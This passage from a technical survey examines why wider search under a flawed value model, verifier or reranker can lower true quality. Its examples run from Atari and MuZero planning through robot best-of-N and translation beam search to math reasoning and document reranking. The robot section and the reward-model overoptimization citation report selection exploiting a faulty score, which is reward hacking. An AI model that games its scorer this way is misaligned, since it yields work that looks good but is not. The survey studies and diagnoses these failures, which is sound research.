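Under these assumptions, the correction restores the right order on average, meaning the agent's action has the higher expected score exactly when it is truly better. But the approximation is accurate only when there are many leaves on both sides. At depth 1 in the same example, it gives a penalty of 1.59, while the exact value is about 0.9.

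Without any retraining, the corrected search scored higher than the plain one at every depth tested, except in Asteroids, and it beat the original agents from depth 1 on. The gains grew with depth, and at depth 4 the scores more than doubled. Hallak and colleagues report roughly five times the original score for BeamRider at that depth, although their plot for the game ends at depth 3.

The experiments multiplied B by a constant, which was tuned by searching for values that worked well. With a constant of zero the method is plain tree search, and with a very large constant it always takes the agent's own action, so its score returns to the agent's. A good setting should therefore avoid most of the damage almost by construction. More impressively, the scores rose far above those of the original agents, which means that the look-ahead contained useful information that plain search was wasting.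 But because the constant was tuned, the experiments don't show that the formula predicts the right amount of penalty.

In Asteroids, plain search did as well as the corrected version. Hallak and colleagues suspect that games differ in how much less accurate the scores for unusual actions are, but they leave a proper study to later work. Someone testing a planning agent therefore can't assume that results from one game or task apply to another.

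### Larger search budgets in MuZero

A full tree tries every action, which few practical systems can afford. Most use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one state at a time. Each round, called a simulation, starts at the current state and moves down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest value of

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average result of the simulations that went through the action, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c is roughly constant. The policy, a second learned function, assigns the action probability π(a | s). When a simulation reaches a new state, the value model scores it, and that score is included in the averages for the actions along the path. Breadth is therefore close to the number of simulations. After the last simulation,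 the agent usually takes the most visited action.

MuZero, a DeepMind system, searches in this way but isn't given the rules of the game. Instead, it learns a model of how states change and which rewards follow. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained MuZero agents with 10 to 50 simulations per action in seven environments and then tested them with up to 625. Searching raised the reward by 7.4 percentage points over the policy alone. But with 625 simulations, the agents' reward was a median of 4.7 points lower than at their normal setting. More search slightly improved performance in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Performance got worse in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman, and showed no clear trend in the other four environments.

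Much of this loss probably came from the learned model of the game. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the true simulator, more simulations helped in every environment except the Atari game Hero, though the median gain was only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents in mazes they had not trained on. Errors in the value model and the policy appeared when the search went further. With the learned model, rewards rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the true simulator, rewards also fell, but only at 3,125 simulations, so a test at a few hundred would have missed this drop.

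Hamrick and colleagues got their most striking result with breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper. Any amount of it made reward collapse, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations the agent can try each action once and then take the one with the highest value. The agent did much worse this way than when it followed the policy without search. This procedure is nearly the same as the depth-1 search in Atari, and the outcome was similar even though the learning method was different. Hamrick and colleagues give the same explanation, that actions the policy rarely takes are more likely to have large value errors.

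However, the comparison changes more than breadth. The breadth-first search also ignores the policy, uses the maximum of the values it finds instead of the average, and chooses by value instead of by number of visits. Any of these differences could contribute to the collapse.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) isolate the policy's role in the learned model's errors. They trained 30 MuZero agents each for Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout. At many states they listed every sequence of four or eight actions, computed the true reward of each with the exact simulator, and compared it with the reward the learned model predicted. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agents' choices became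 more predictable.

The errors also limit how far planning can improve an agent. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training badly mispredicted the rewards that the same agent's later, better behaviour would earn. A search with that model may pass over the better behaviour because the model predicts too little reward for it.

He and colleagues next gave the search a policy that treats all actions as equally likely, but kept the averaging. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model then failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than planning with the true simulator. So averaging doesn't protect a search that simulates unfamiliar actions. With the trained policy restored, planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. A closer look at Cart Pole showed that the policy helped by keeping the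 search on action sequences for which the model's predictions were more accurate.

These planning tests examine the learned model of rewards and state changes, since He et al. replaced the usual value model at the leaves with random playouts. The evidence still bears on search breadth, because each action sequence is scored by its predicted reward, and that score becomes less accurate in the same places as the Atari values did.

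### Why AlphaZero-style programs gain from more search

Board games provide the main counterexample. AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, learns from games against itself with a few hundred simulations per move, but it can use far more at play and gets stronger when it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the program as combining one network for policy and value with Monte Carlo tree search over the exact rules of the game. MuZero has to learn its model, yet Hamrick and colleagues note that its developers found larger budgets helped in Go as well. In the Hamrick team's own experiments on a small 9×9 board, search at play raised the share of games won against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, from 40 to 72 percent.

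Several parts of the design prevent the failure, and the experiments above suggest that the policy matters most. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 90 percent and another 1 percent, the first move's average value stays at 0.5, and untried moves start at 0. With MuZero's constants, and ignoring all other moves, the search first tries the unlikely move after about 1,600 simulations, whereas a full tree search tries it immediately. A tenfold increase in simulations therefore mostly explores familiar moves more deeply, and the number of unfamiliar positions grows much more slowly than the number of simulations.

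Averaging weakens the selection effect, because the plain average of many noisy scores is right in expectation even though their maximum is too high. The search sends more simulations towards moves with good scores, so its averages aren't completely unbiased. But those extra simulations also reach the positions that follow an overrated one, and the scores of these later positions can bring its average back down.

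Training also includes moves that the program doesn't consider best. During self-play, the search adds random noise to the policy at the current position, and for at least part of training, the program samples its moves in proportion to their visit counts. The value model therefore gets examples of what happens after weaker moves. Games also end in wins, losses or draws under fixed rules. These results correct the value model during training, and a search that reaches the end of a game uses the true result instead of an estimate.

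None of this is an absolute guarantee, because the bonus for an untried move grows with the square root of the number of simulations, so a large enough budget eventually reaches moves to which the policy assigns low probability. Hamrick and colleagues note that a depth-limited search converges to the breadth-first result as the number of simulations approaches infinity. In the environments where their agents got worse, search may have reached the harmful range with fewer simulations than it needs in Go.

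Self-play also misses some positions. KataGo, a Go program of the same general type, plays at a superhuman level, but opponents trained specifically to exploit it have beaten it by steering games into positions that its self-play had not produced. Ordinary opponents have little reason to seek out these positions, so strong results from wider search in normal games are good evidence about normal games but much weaker evidence about play against an opponent who is looking for the value model's mistakes.

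### Best-of-N for a robot arm

Robot control can test selection without tree search. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time. A verifier simulated each movement and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The simulated robot carried out the first five control steps of the highest-scoring movement and then chose again, up to 40 times per episode. The study covers 60 task cases with ten episodes each.

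The verifier here is a physics simulator rather than a learned model, and the researchers deliberately added errors to it. One version misplaces objects by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The other two make the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Because the simulator has no training data for the candidates to depart from, the experiment tests selection with a faulty score but not input shift in a trained value model. On learned scores, Khattar and colleagues cite Bakshi and Bose, who found that planning with rewards learned from human preferences can cut the true return by up to 76 percent.

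Overall, wider search still helped. The table pools the three faulty verifiers and compares them with an accurate one.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty verifiers | 75 candidates, accurate verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episodes with a safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The errors prevented about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations. With misplaced objects and 75 candidates, the winning movements scored 0.190 on average, but the same movements scored 0.020 in the accurate simulator.

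Khattar and colleagues also report cases in which performance fell. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with a verifier that modelled the arm as over-responsive, safe completion dropped from 82 percent at 30 candidates to 70 percent at 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. They picked these cases after seeing the results, and each figure rests on 50 episodes, though the decline remained when they extended the runs to 90. The verifier's average score also fell over this range, so these cases don't clearly show quality falling as the score rises. A frying-pan task comes closer to showing this. Between 5 and 75 candidates, the verifier's score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while the accurate score slipped from just above zero to just below. The robot almost never completed the task with the faulty verifier, but always did with the accurate one.

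Counting the unsafe movements that the verifier predicted to be safe shows the mechanism more directly. With misplaced objects, Khattar and colleagues took saved sets of 75 candidates and repeated the choice using only the first few. They discarded every movement with a predicted violation and kept the best of the rest. The chosen movement was unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Part of this increase may have another cause, because the 5-candidate count leaves out 268 decisions where none of the candidates looked safe, and these were probably dangerous situations to begin with. The counts for the other two verifiers don't have this omission, and they rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, although the robot had reached somewhat different situations at each search breadth. A safety filter can't remove these movements because it predicts that they are safe.

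The researchers then had the robot draw a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. At 75 candidates, the best settings raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent with the under-responsive arm and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent with the over-responsive one. With misplaced objects the gain was only 1.3 percentage points, and no single setting was best in every condition.

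The two larger gains are each about 1.5 times their standard error if the episodes are treated as independent, and each comes from the best of four settings. With these gains, the faulty verifiers also exceed the 49.8 percent that the accurate verifier reached with ordinary best-of-N, so avoiding the verifier's errors can't fully explain them. Some of the gain may be chance, or a little randomness may help the arm leave positions where the top-scored movement repeatedly fails to make progress.

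## Recognising the failure in language-model search

Machine translation researchers reported this failure several years before Cobbe and colleagues built their math verifier. A neural translation model writes one word at a time and gives every possible next word a probability. Beam search keeps the partial translations with the highest total probability, so the same network generates and scores the candidates. Developers train the network to predict the next word of human translations, not to rank complete translations.

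### Wider beams in machine translation

*Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) measured output quality at beam widths from 1 to 250. Beam width is the number of partial outputs the search keeps. At width 1, the search takes the most probable word every time. The scores measure overlap with human-written references, and higher is better.

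| Task | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 25 | Width 100 | Width 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| English to French | 40.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 35.0 |
| Summarisation | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| Image captioning | 29.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.8 |

In both translation tasks, output quality was already worse at a search width of 100 than at a width of 1. Summarisation lost only about 1 point from its peak, and captioning never fell below its starting level. The wider searches found more probable outputs, so the model's score improved while quality fell.

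Cohen and Beck traced the losses to words near the start of the output to which the model gave very low probability. Suppose a bad translation starts with a word of probability 0.01, while a better one starts with the most probable word, at 0.5. The bad translation starts 3.9 behind in log-probability. If each of its next 20 words is 22 percent more probable than the corresponding word of the better translation, it gains about 4.0 and finishes with the higher score, although a narrow beam would have dropped it after the first word.

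At width 5, 386 of the English–German translations began with a word other than the model's first choice. Of these, 200 were better than the width-1 translation and 169 were worse. As the beam got wider, more translations departed early from the model's preferred words, and most of the additional ones were worse. When Cohen and Beck stopped the search from choosing words far less probable than the best option, translation quality no longer fell as the beam widened. This supports their explanation. However, a strict enough limit makes any wide beam behave like a narrow one, and they tuned the limit on held-out data.

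Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the model gives the later words of a bad translation high probability because the words before them are unlike those it saw in training. In ordinary training, the model always predicts the next word from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own words, which may be wrong. This mismatch, known as exposure bias, is a form of input shift.

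Researchers trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on four other kinds of text, including legal documents and film subtitles. For each test sentence, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of the correct translation with those it gave to the words of an unrelated sentence of the same length. The correct translation's words were clearly more probable only at the first few positions. After that, the two were about equally probable, so an unrelated sentence that is kept through the start of the search receives almost no further penalty. The model translated one German sentence meaning "We found him" as "Do not pass it".

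With the better of two standard training set-ups, quality on the unfamiliar text fell from 11.2 at width 4 to 9.4 at width 50. The share of fluent but unrelated translations was 27 percent at width 1 and 39 percent at width 50. Wang and Sennrich then continued training on the model's own translations, using overlap with the reference as the objective. After this, quality fell by 1.1 points between widths 4 and 50 instead of 1.8, and the share of unrelated translations at width 50 was 32 percent. So exposure bias explains at most part of the problem. The new objective may also have helped for other reasons, and the difference between 39 and 32 percent is only about 1.5 times its standard error, with 200 hand-checked translations per system.

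Other explanations do not depend on unfamiliar input. The total probability of a text can only fall as it gets longer, which gives short outputs an advantage, and a wider beam is more likely to contain a translation that stops too soon. According to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), many researchers blame this bias for the decline. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) reports tests at widths from 1 to 800 in French–English translation and speech recognition. With scores adjusted for length, quality did not decline as the beam widened. Without the adjustment, outputs that ended too early were the smallest group of errors but contributed most to the loss in quality between widths 5 and 400.

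Flawed training data is another cause. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes models that sometimes copy the source sentence instead of translating it, because some of their training examples did the same. For English–French, copies made up 2.6 percent of outputs at beam width 1 and 3.5 percent at width 20. The first word of a copy is improbable but the rest is easy to predict, so a wide beam is more likely to keep the copy. Filtering the training data and restricting the search greatly reduced the decline. Cohen and Beck regard copying as a special case of their own explanation.

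Wider beams do not make outputs worse in every task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found no decline in two tasks where the model writes one character at a time, such as producing the inflected form of a word. Translation is a good precedent for a search that finds higher scores and worse outputs, but it is weak evidence about how search width in training affects the result. In the tasks where a length adjustment removed the decline, a known bias in the score is enough to explain it.

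### Separate verifiers and the first limits

Later systems score complete solutions with a separate value model. With the GSM8K verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy improved as the number of solutions to choose from rose to about 400 per problem, four times the 100 used in training, and then began to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the true reward under best-of-N can also rise at first and then fall as N grows. The GSM8K result suggests that a verifier can still help when search is wider than in training, so a developer has to measure where accuracy starts to fall.

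### Beam search against repeated sampling

In February 2025, Yu and colleagues compared verifier-guided beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions and no verifier intervenes. They used two generators of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. To test unfamiliar problems, they also left one MATH level out of training and tested on it, once with level 4 and once with level 5.

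The experiments tested two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, was trained on 50 sampled solutions per problem for GSM8K and 100 for MATH. A process reward model, which scores the correctness of each step, was trained on a public dataset of labelled steps.

At each step, the search scored K partial solutions, kept the best b, and had the generator write K/b continuations of each. Yu and colleagues measured coverage in two tests. In the first, they raised b and drew eight continuations per kept solution, so K grew along with the number of solutions returned. In the second, they held b at 8 and raised only K.

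*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up about value models that estimate their own uncertainty, reports coverage for Mistral on GSM8K with an outcome value model.

| Solutions returned | Candidates scored per step in beam search | Coverage, repeated sampling | Coverage, beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 64 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
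| 16 | 128 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

Beam search never got worse in this comparison, but it gained only 10 points between 1 and 16 solutions, while repeated sampling gained 38 and overtook it. The comparison also favours beam search, which generates about eight times as many steps to return the same number of solutions.

The gap was larger on MATH. The next table gives DeepSeekMath's coverage with beam search minus its coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points.

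| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
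| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the flaw is worse on harder and on unfamiliar problems. The trend with difficulty is strong, though part of it may be a ceiling effect. If 32 independent attempts and beam search both solve nearly every easy problem, there's little room for a gap between them. The evidence on unfamiliar problems is weaker. When a level was left out of training, the outcome value model fell a further 6.5 to 9 points behind repeated sampling, but the process reward model fell only 1 to 2. The generator had not trained on the missing level either, so it changed too. The process reward model's larger losses may simply be due to its training data, which was noisy and lacked some labels.

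The second test shows the effect of search breadth more directly because the number of returned solutions stays the same. Generating more candidates by raising K alone brought no improvement on MATH and sometimes lowered coverage. In the follow-up, which kept 16 solutions and raised K from 32 to 256, coverage on GSM8K fell clearly.

### How the search discards correct paths

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every selection in runs that scored 64 candidates per step and kept 8. They had the generator finish each partial solution several times (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They could then separate failed searches in which the generator had produced no valid candidate at some step from those in which valid candidates existed but the verifier ranked all of them too low to be kept.

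The second kind made up 77 to 89 percent of failures across models and settings. It happened most often when few of the candidates were valid, the situation Dalal and colleagues model with a single correct candidate. Yu and colleagues also tested the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved little, levelled off or fell. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap to a perfect selector, but the gap was still large when 16 were kept.

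These percentages probably overstate how badly the verifier ranked the candidates. A partial solution that leads to the right answer only 2 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of counting as valid after 16 attempts, but a good value model should still give it a low score. If the search drops that candidate for others that look more promising but all turn out to be dead ends, it fails to solve the problem, even though the verifier may have estimated each candidate's chance of success reasonably well. A method that kept some lower-ranked candidates might have succeeded.

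### Lost coverage and wrong final choices

A search can fail by discarding every correct path, so that it returns no correct solution. It can also fail when it returns a correct solution along with several wrong ones and the final selection picks a wrong one. A better final selector can fix only the second kind of failure.

Best-of-N can go wrong only in the final selection, because it discards nothing before then. Beam search can also discard correct candidates during the search, and the coverage figures above measure only that problem. When a reliable external check is available, such as a formal proof verifier, coverage is what matters, because the check will identify any correct solution in the set. On such tasks, Yu and colleagues' results are a good reason to prefer many independent attempts once the budget is large.

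When a system must return one answer without a check, its accuracy is the coverage multiplied by the chance of picking a correct solution when there is one. With 16 solutions on GSM8K, suppose the final selector succeeds on 85 percent of the problems that repeated sampling covers, and on 92 percent of those that beam search covers because more of its solutions are correct. Repeated sampling would then answer 77.2 percent of all problems correctly and beam search 78.9 percent, despite its lower coverage. Choosing the better method for such a system therefore requires measuring the accuracy of its final answers.

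### A value model that kept helping

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured final answers and found that wider search kept helping. The generators were DeepSeek reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which write thousands of words of working before they answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues guided them with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 120 problems from four high-school math competitions.

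In the next table, the budget is the number of partial solutions the generator writes at each step. Plain majority voting gets the same number of complete solutions and returns the most common answer without a value model.

| Generator | Budget | Majority voting | Value-guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
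| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Accuracy with the two larger generators was still rising at the largest budgets tested. But the 14-billion-parameter model's advantage over voting was only 1.4 points, less than two problems out of 120, and voting was ahead by 7 points on one of the four competitions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning was becoming less like the value model's training data. The budgets also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much of the shrinking advantage comes from generator size.

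Wang and colleagues collected 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 problems from four DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each solution off at four random points and had the smallest model write the rest. After they removed the problems that the smallest model never solved, about 45,000 problems and 2.5 million examples remained. The value model was therefore trained on partial solutions from all four models, but its labels were based on whether the smallest model could solve the problem from there. A promising start that only a stronger model can complete would get too low a score.

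Training on more examples per problem doesn't explain the success, because each problem had 56, about as many as Yu and colleagues used, and the search went up to 256 candidates. The main difference in the data is the number of problems, since MATH has only 7,500 for training. More problems and more varied beginnings may have made the scores less noisy, though no experiment varied these separately.

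The search also selected far less aggressively. It scored blocks of 4,096 tokens, kept half of them and wrote two continuations of each. The average solution was about 11,000 tokens long, so the search used the value model only about three times per solution. Keeping half of the candidates can at most double the share of any kind of solution, so three rounds can raise it at most eightfold. The search on GSM8K kept one candidate in eight and could do so up to ten times, which allows an increase by a factor of about a billion. In practice, solutions that the verifier scored too highly could fill the whole set long before the search reached that limit.

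Two further tests fit this explanation. On one of the competitions, accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues used shorter blocks, which require more selections per solution. At every budget, keeping half of the candidates also worked better than keeping a smaller share. They compared these settings on the same competitions they used for the final results, which may slightly overstate the method's performance.

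The search chose its final answer by the same kind of weighted vote that Snell and colleagues used, in which solutions that share an answer pool their scores. When it instead returned the single solution with the highest score, it no longer had the same advantage over choosing among complete solutions. A wrong solution with an inflated score can be selected this way on its own, but its answer wins a vote only if other solutions reach it too.

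Part of the gain came from the value model's choices during the search, rather than from the final weighted vote. With the smallest generator, search reached 45.7 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for weighted voting over 256 independent solutions. Wang and colleagues also ran the search with randomly chosen blocks and the same weighted vote at the end, and it did worse at every budget than when the value model chose the blocks.

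The choice of value model also mattered. With two public process reward models of 7 billion parameters, search reached 40.2 and 41.6 percent, barely above the 39.8 and 41.2 percent from weighted voting with the same models. Wang and colleagues think the long solutions were unlike the models' training text. This probable mismatch made the search nearly useless but not harmful, so someone looking only for a falling curve would miss the failure.

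These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. The comparison with voting concerns final answers, and value-guided search may have produced better answers than voting even if its coverage was lower than that of independent sampling. Its accuracy also remained below the coverage of independent sampling, so on many problems independent sampling produced a correct solution but the search did not return one.

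### When the search rule is at fault

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) separated the value model from the rule that uses its scores. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, they applied AlphaZero-style tree search to GSM8K and to Game24, an arithmetic puzzle. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to generate solutions, treating each line as one action. They trained the value model on 51 different solutions per problem, then enlarged the trees by raising their width, depth and number of simulations together.

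On GSM8K, average accuracy was 56.0 percent with small trees, 56.7 percent with medium trees and 53.6 percent with large trees. Best-of-32 with the same value model reached 53.4 percent, about the same as the large trees, which generated roughly five times as much text. On Game24, accuracy fell from 84.3 percent with medium trees to 82.9 percent with large trees, not much more than it varied between search settings.

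The value model learned only from solutions that the generator wrote without search, so a large tree could reach partial solutions unlike those in the model's training data. The board-game programs that gain from more search have a similar design, but they learn from games they played with search.

That difference can't be the whole cause, because Ugadiarov and colleagues reversed the decline without retraining anything. In the trees behind wrong answers, the search had spent most of its simulations on a few first lines and hardly explored the others. It then favoured the most visited line, so an early mistake in the scores could decide the result. Their new rule divides the simulations evenly among several first lines, drops the worse half, and repeats this until one remains. It also adds random noise when choosing which lines to consider. With this rule, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.1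 percent with small trees to 57.9 and then 58.4 percent with large ones. In a separate test, going back to the old rule for the first line lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

Before retraining, a developer who sees accuracy fall as the search grows may want to check how many simulations each option received. If nearly all went to one or two options, the value model may still have useful information that the search isn't using.

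## Recognising the failure in document reranking

Reranking is simpler than search with a language model because the candidates already exist and the system selects among them only once. If a reranker returns worse documents when it scores more candidates, repeated selection can't be the cause.

### How a cross-encoder learns from near misses

Most rerankers are cross-encoders, which score one query–document pair at a time. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) gives a typical training recipe. For each query with a known relevant document, the researchers drew seven non-relevant documents at random from the top 100 returned by BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. A common training objective for such a group is

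$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_0}}{\sum_{j=0}^{7} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the relevant document and $s_1$ to $s_7$ are the scores of the near misses. The loss shrinks as the relevant document's score rises above the other seven.

Near misses are useful because they are hard to tell from the relevant document, whereas a random document is usually too easy to teach the model much. But the objective only involves documents in the group, so if the reranker gives a high score to a dishwasher patent for a medical query, nothing in this training corrects it. The patent may well have appeared in training as a near miss for a query about kitchens, so only its pairing with the medical query is new. When a reranker trained this way scores 1,000 documents, 90 percent of them come from ranks that supplied no near misses. At 5,000 documents, 98 percent do.

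First-stage retrievers are often embedding models, which turn the query and each document separately into lists of numbers and compare the lists. Including unrelated documents in their training takes little extra computation, because a document's numbers can be reused for every query in a training batch. A cross-encoder has to process each query-document pair from scratch. Jacob and colleagues cite the developers of mGTE, who trained their embedding model with 16,384 non-relevant documents at a time and their reranker with four.

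### Scoring up to 5,000 documents

In the first version of their study, from November 2024, Jacob and colleagues combined three retrievers with five rerankers. The retrievers were BM25 and embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage AI. The rerankers were the open models BGE and Jina, one commercial model from Cohere and two from Voyage. Five of the eight datasets were academic, including SciFact, where the task is to find papers that bear on a scientific claim. The other three were company datasets about financial filings, manufacturing and software documentation. Jacob and colleagues avoided relying on the most popular benchmarks because developers often tune rerankers on them.

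They measured recall at 10, the share of the labelled relevant documents that reach the final top ten. The table gives average recall on the company datasets, in percent. With ten documents, a reranker can only reorder the list, so the first column is the retriever's own result. A perfect reranker would always put the relevant documents first.

| Retriever | Reranker | 10 documents | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
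| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | BGE | 51.4 | 67.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| BM25 | Cohere | 51.4 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| BM25 | Voyage | 51.4 | 69.9 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| BM25 | Perfect | 51.4 | 76.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 |
| OpenAI | BGE | 82.5 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI | Cohere | 82.5 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| OpenAI | Voyage | 82.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| OpenAI | Perfect | 82.5 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

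When reranking 5,000 documents, each reranker performs about equally well with either retriever. The collections were limited to about 10,000 documents, so at that point the reranker's own scores almost entirely determine the results. These are 23 to 28 points better than BM25 alone but 4 to 8 points worse than the OpenAI retriever alone. A developer who tests a reranker only with BM25 will therefore see wider search improve the results, even though the best result with BM25 is worse than the OpenAI retriever achieves with no reranker.

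The averages for the academic datasets fall more steeply, but one dataset of biology questions distorts them. On that dataset, reranking only 100 documents with BGE reduced the OpenAI retriever's recall from 52.4 to 4.1 percent. Picking ten of those 100 documents at random would have given about 8.8 percent. The queries were reasoning texts written by a language model, which may be very unlike the queries BGE was trained on. Since 100 documents is an ordinary depth for reranking, the failure probably has more to do with the queries than with search breadth.

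When the biology questions are excluded, the decline is smaller and differs greatly between rerankers. On the other four academic datasets, the OpenAI retriever alone averages 41.8 percent. Adding Voyage's main reranker raises the average to 43.6 percent at 100 documents but lowers it to 29.3 percent at 5,000, while Jina's stays almost level and averages 41.2 percent at 5,000.

The July 2025 revision leaves out Voyage's smaller reranker and reports results for 87 combinations of dataset, retriever and reranker. In 75 of them, reranking beat the retriever at some depth. The greatest depth gave the best result in only 6. In 44 of the 75, the reranker did worse at the greatest depth than the retriever alone. These combinations share datasets and models, so they are far from 87 independent tests, but the pattern appears with more than one reranker.

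### Unrelated documents near the top

Jacob and colleagues call a document a "phantom hit" when a reranker scores it above the relevant one although it has no apparent connection to the query. For a SciFact claim about how a molecule binds to two ion channels, the OpenAI retriever ranked the relevant paper first and a trial of an exercise programme for older people 3,646th. The BGE reranker ranked the exercise trial third and the relevant paper 35th. For a claim about blood lactate in Gabonese children, Cohere's reranker ranked a text about a sink with a built-in dishwasher fourth. That entry is faulty because its text doesn't match its title, which is about a mouse model of bone-marrow cancer, so it would look unusual next to any query.

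The researchers looked for such cases among queries where recall was lower when reranking 5,000 documents than when reranking 100, so the examples illustrate the error but do not show how common it is.

A fall in recall can also be an artefact of the labels. If some relevant documents are unlabelled, a reranker that finds them may push labelled ones out of the top ten, which lowers its measured recall. Jacob and colleagues checked rerankers' choices by hand and rejected this explanation, though they don't report how many they checked. Their examples suggest that the labels have gaps. For the claim that many human proteins undergo lysine acetylation, the retriever and Voyage's reranker both rank a review of lysine acetylation first, but the dataset counts it as non-relevant. This gap can't explain why recall falls as the list gets longer, because a document that the retriever ranks first is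 among the candidates at every depth. Only unlabelled relevant documents deep in the retriever's list could explain that, and the exercise trial is clearly not relevant.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that rerankers are trained on too few non-relevant documents, and mostly on ones that a retriever has already selected. They also compare reranking to an ensemble, a combination of models with different weaknesses. In a short list, a document needs a high score from both the retriever and the reranker to reach the top ten. As the list grows, the retriever excludes fewer documents, and an error by the reranker alone is enough to put a non-relevant one in the top ten. This would explain why recall often rises before it falls. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either by retraining a reranker, and the training data of the commercial models isn't public.

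### Models that read many documents at once

Jacob and colleagues also tried listwise reranking, in which a model reads several documents together and puts them in order. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini without further training. It sorted 20 documents at a time, starting at the bottom of the retriever's list, and then sorted the best ten of each group with the next ten above them. Recall was substantially higher than with the cross-encoders, and it kept improving up to 1,000 documents, the most they tested.

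The procedure may account for part of this. A document at rank 1,000 has to finish in the upper half of 99 successive groups to reach the final ten, whereas a cross-encoder can place it there by overrating it once. The program also kept the retriever's order whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. This happened in about 5 percent of calls when reranking 100 documents and usually about 10 percent when reranking 1,000, almost always because the model judged nothing in the group relevant. In those groups, the retriever's ranking limited the errors. Since gpt-4o-mini is a different kind of model from the cross-encoders, the comparison doesn't show that listwise reading alone caused the improvement. Jacob and colleagues consider the method too slow for practical use.

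*Glance* (Metinov and Arziev, 2026) puts all the candidate passages into one input. A 9-billion-parameter language model reads every passage once, and a short question about each passage then produces its relevance score. Training changes only the scoring component and an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

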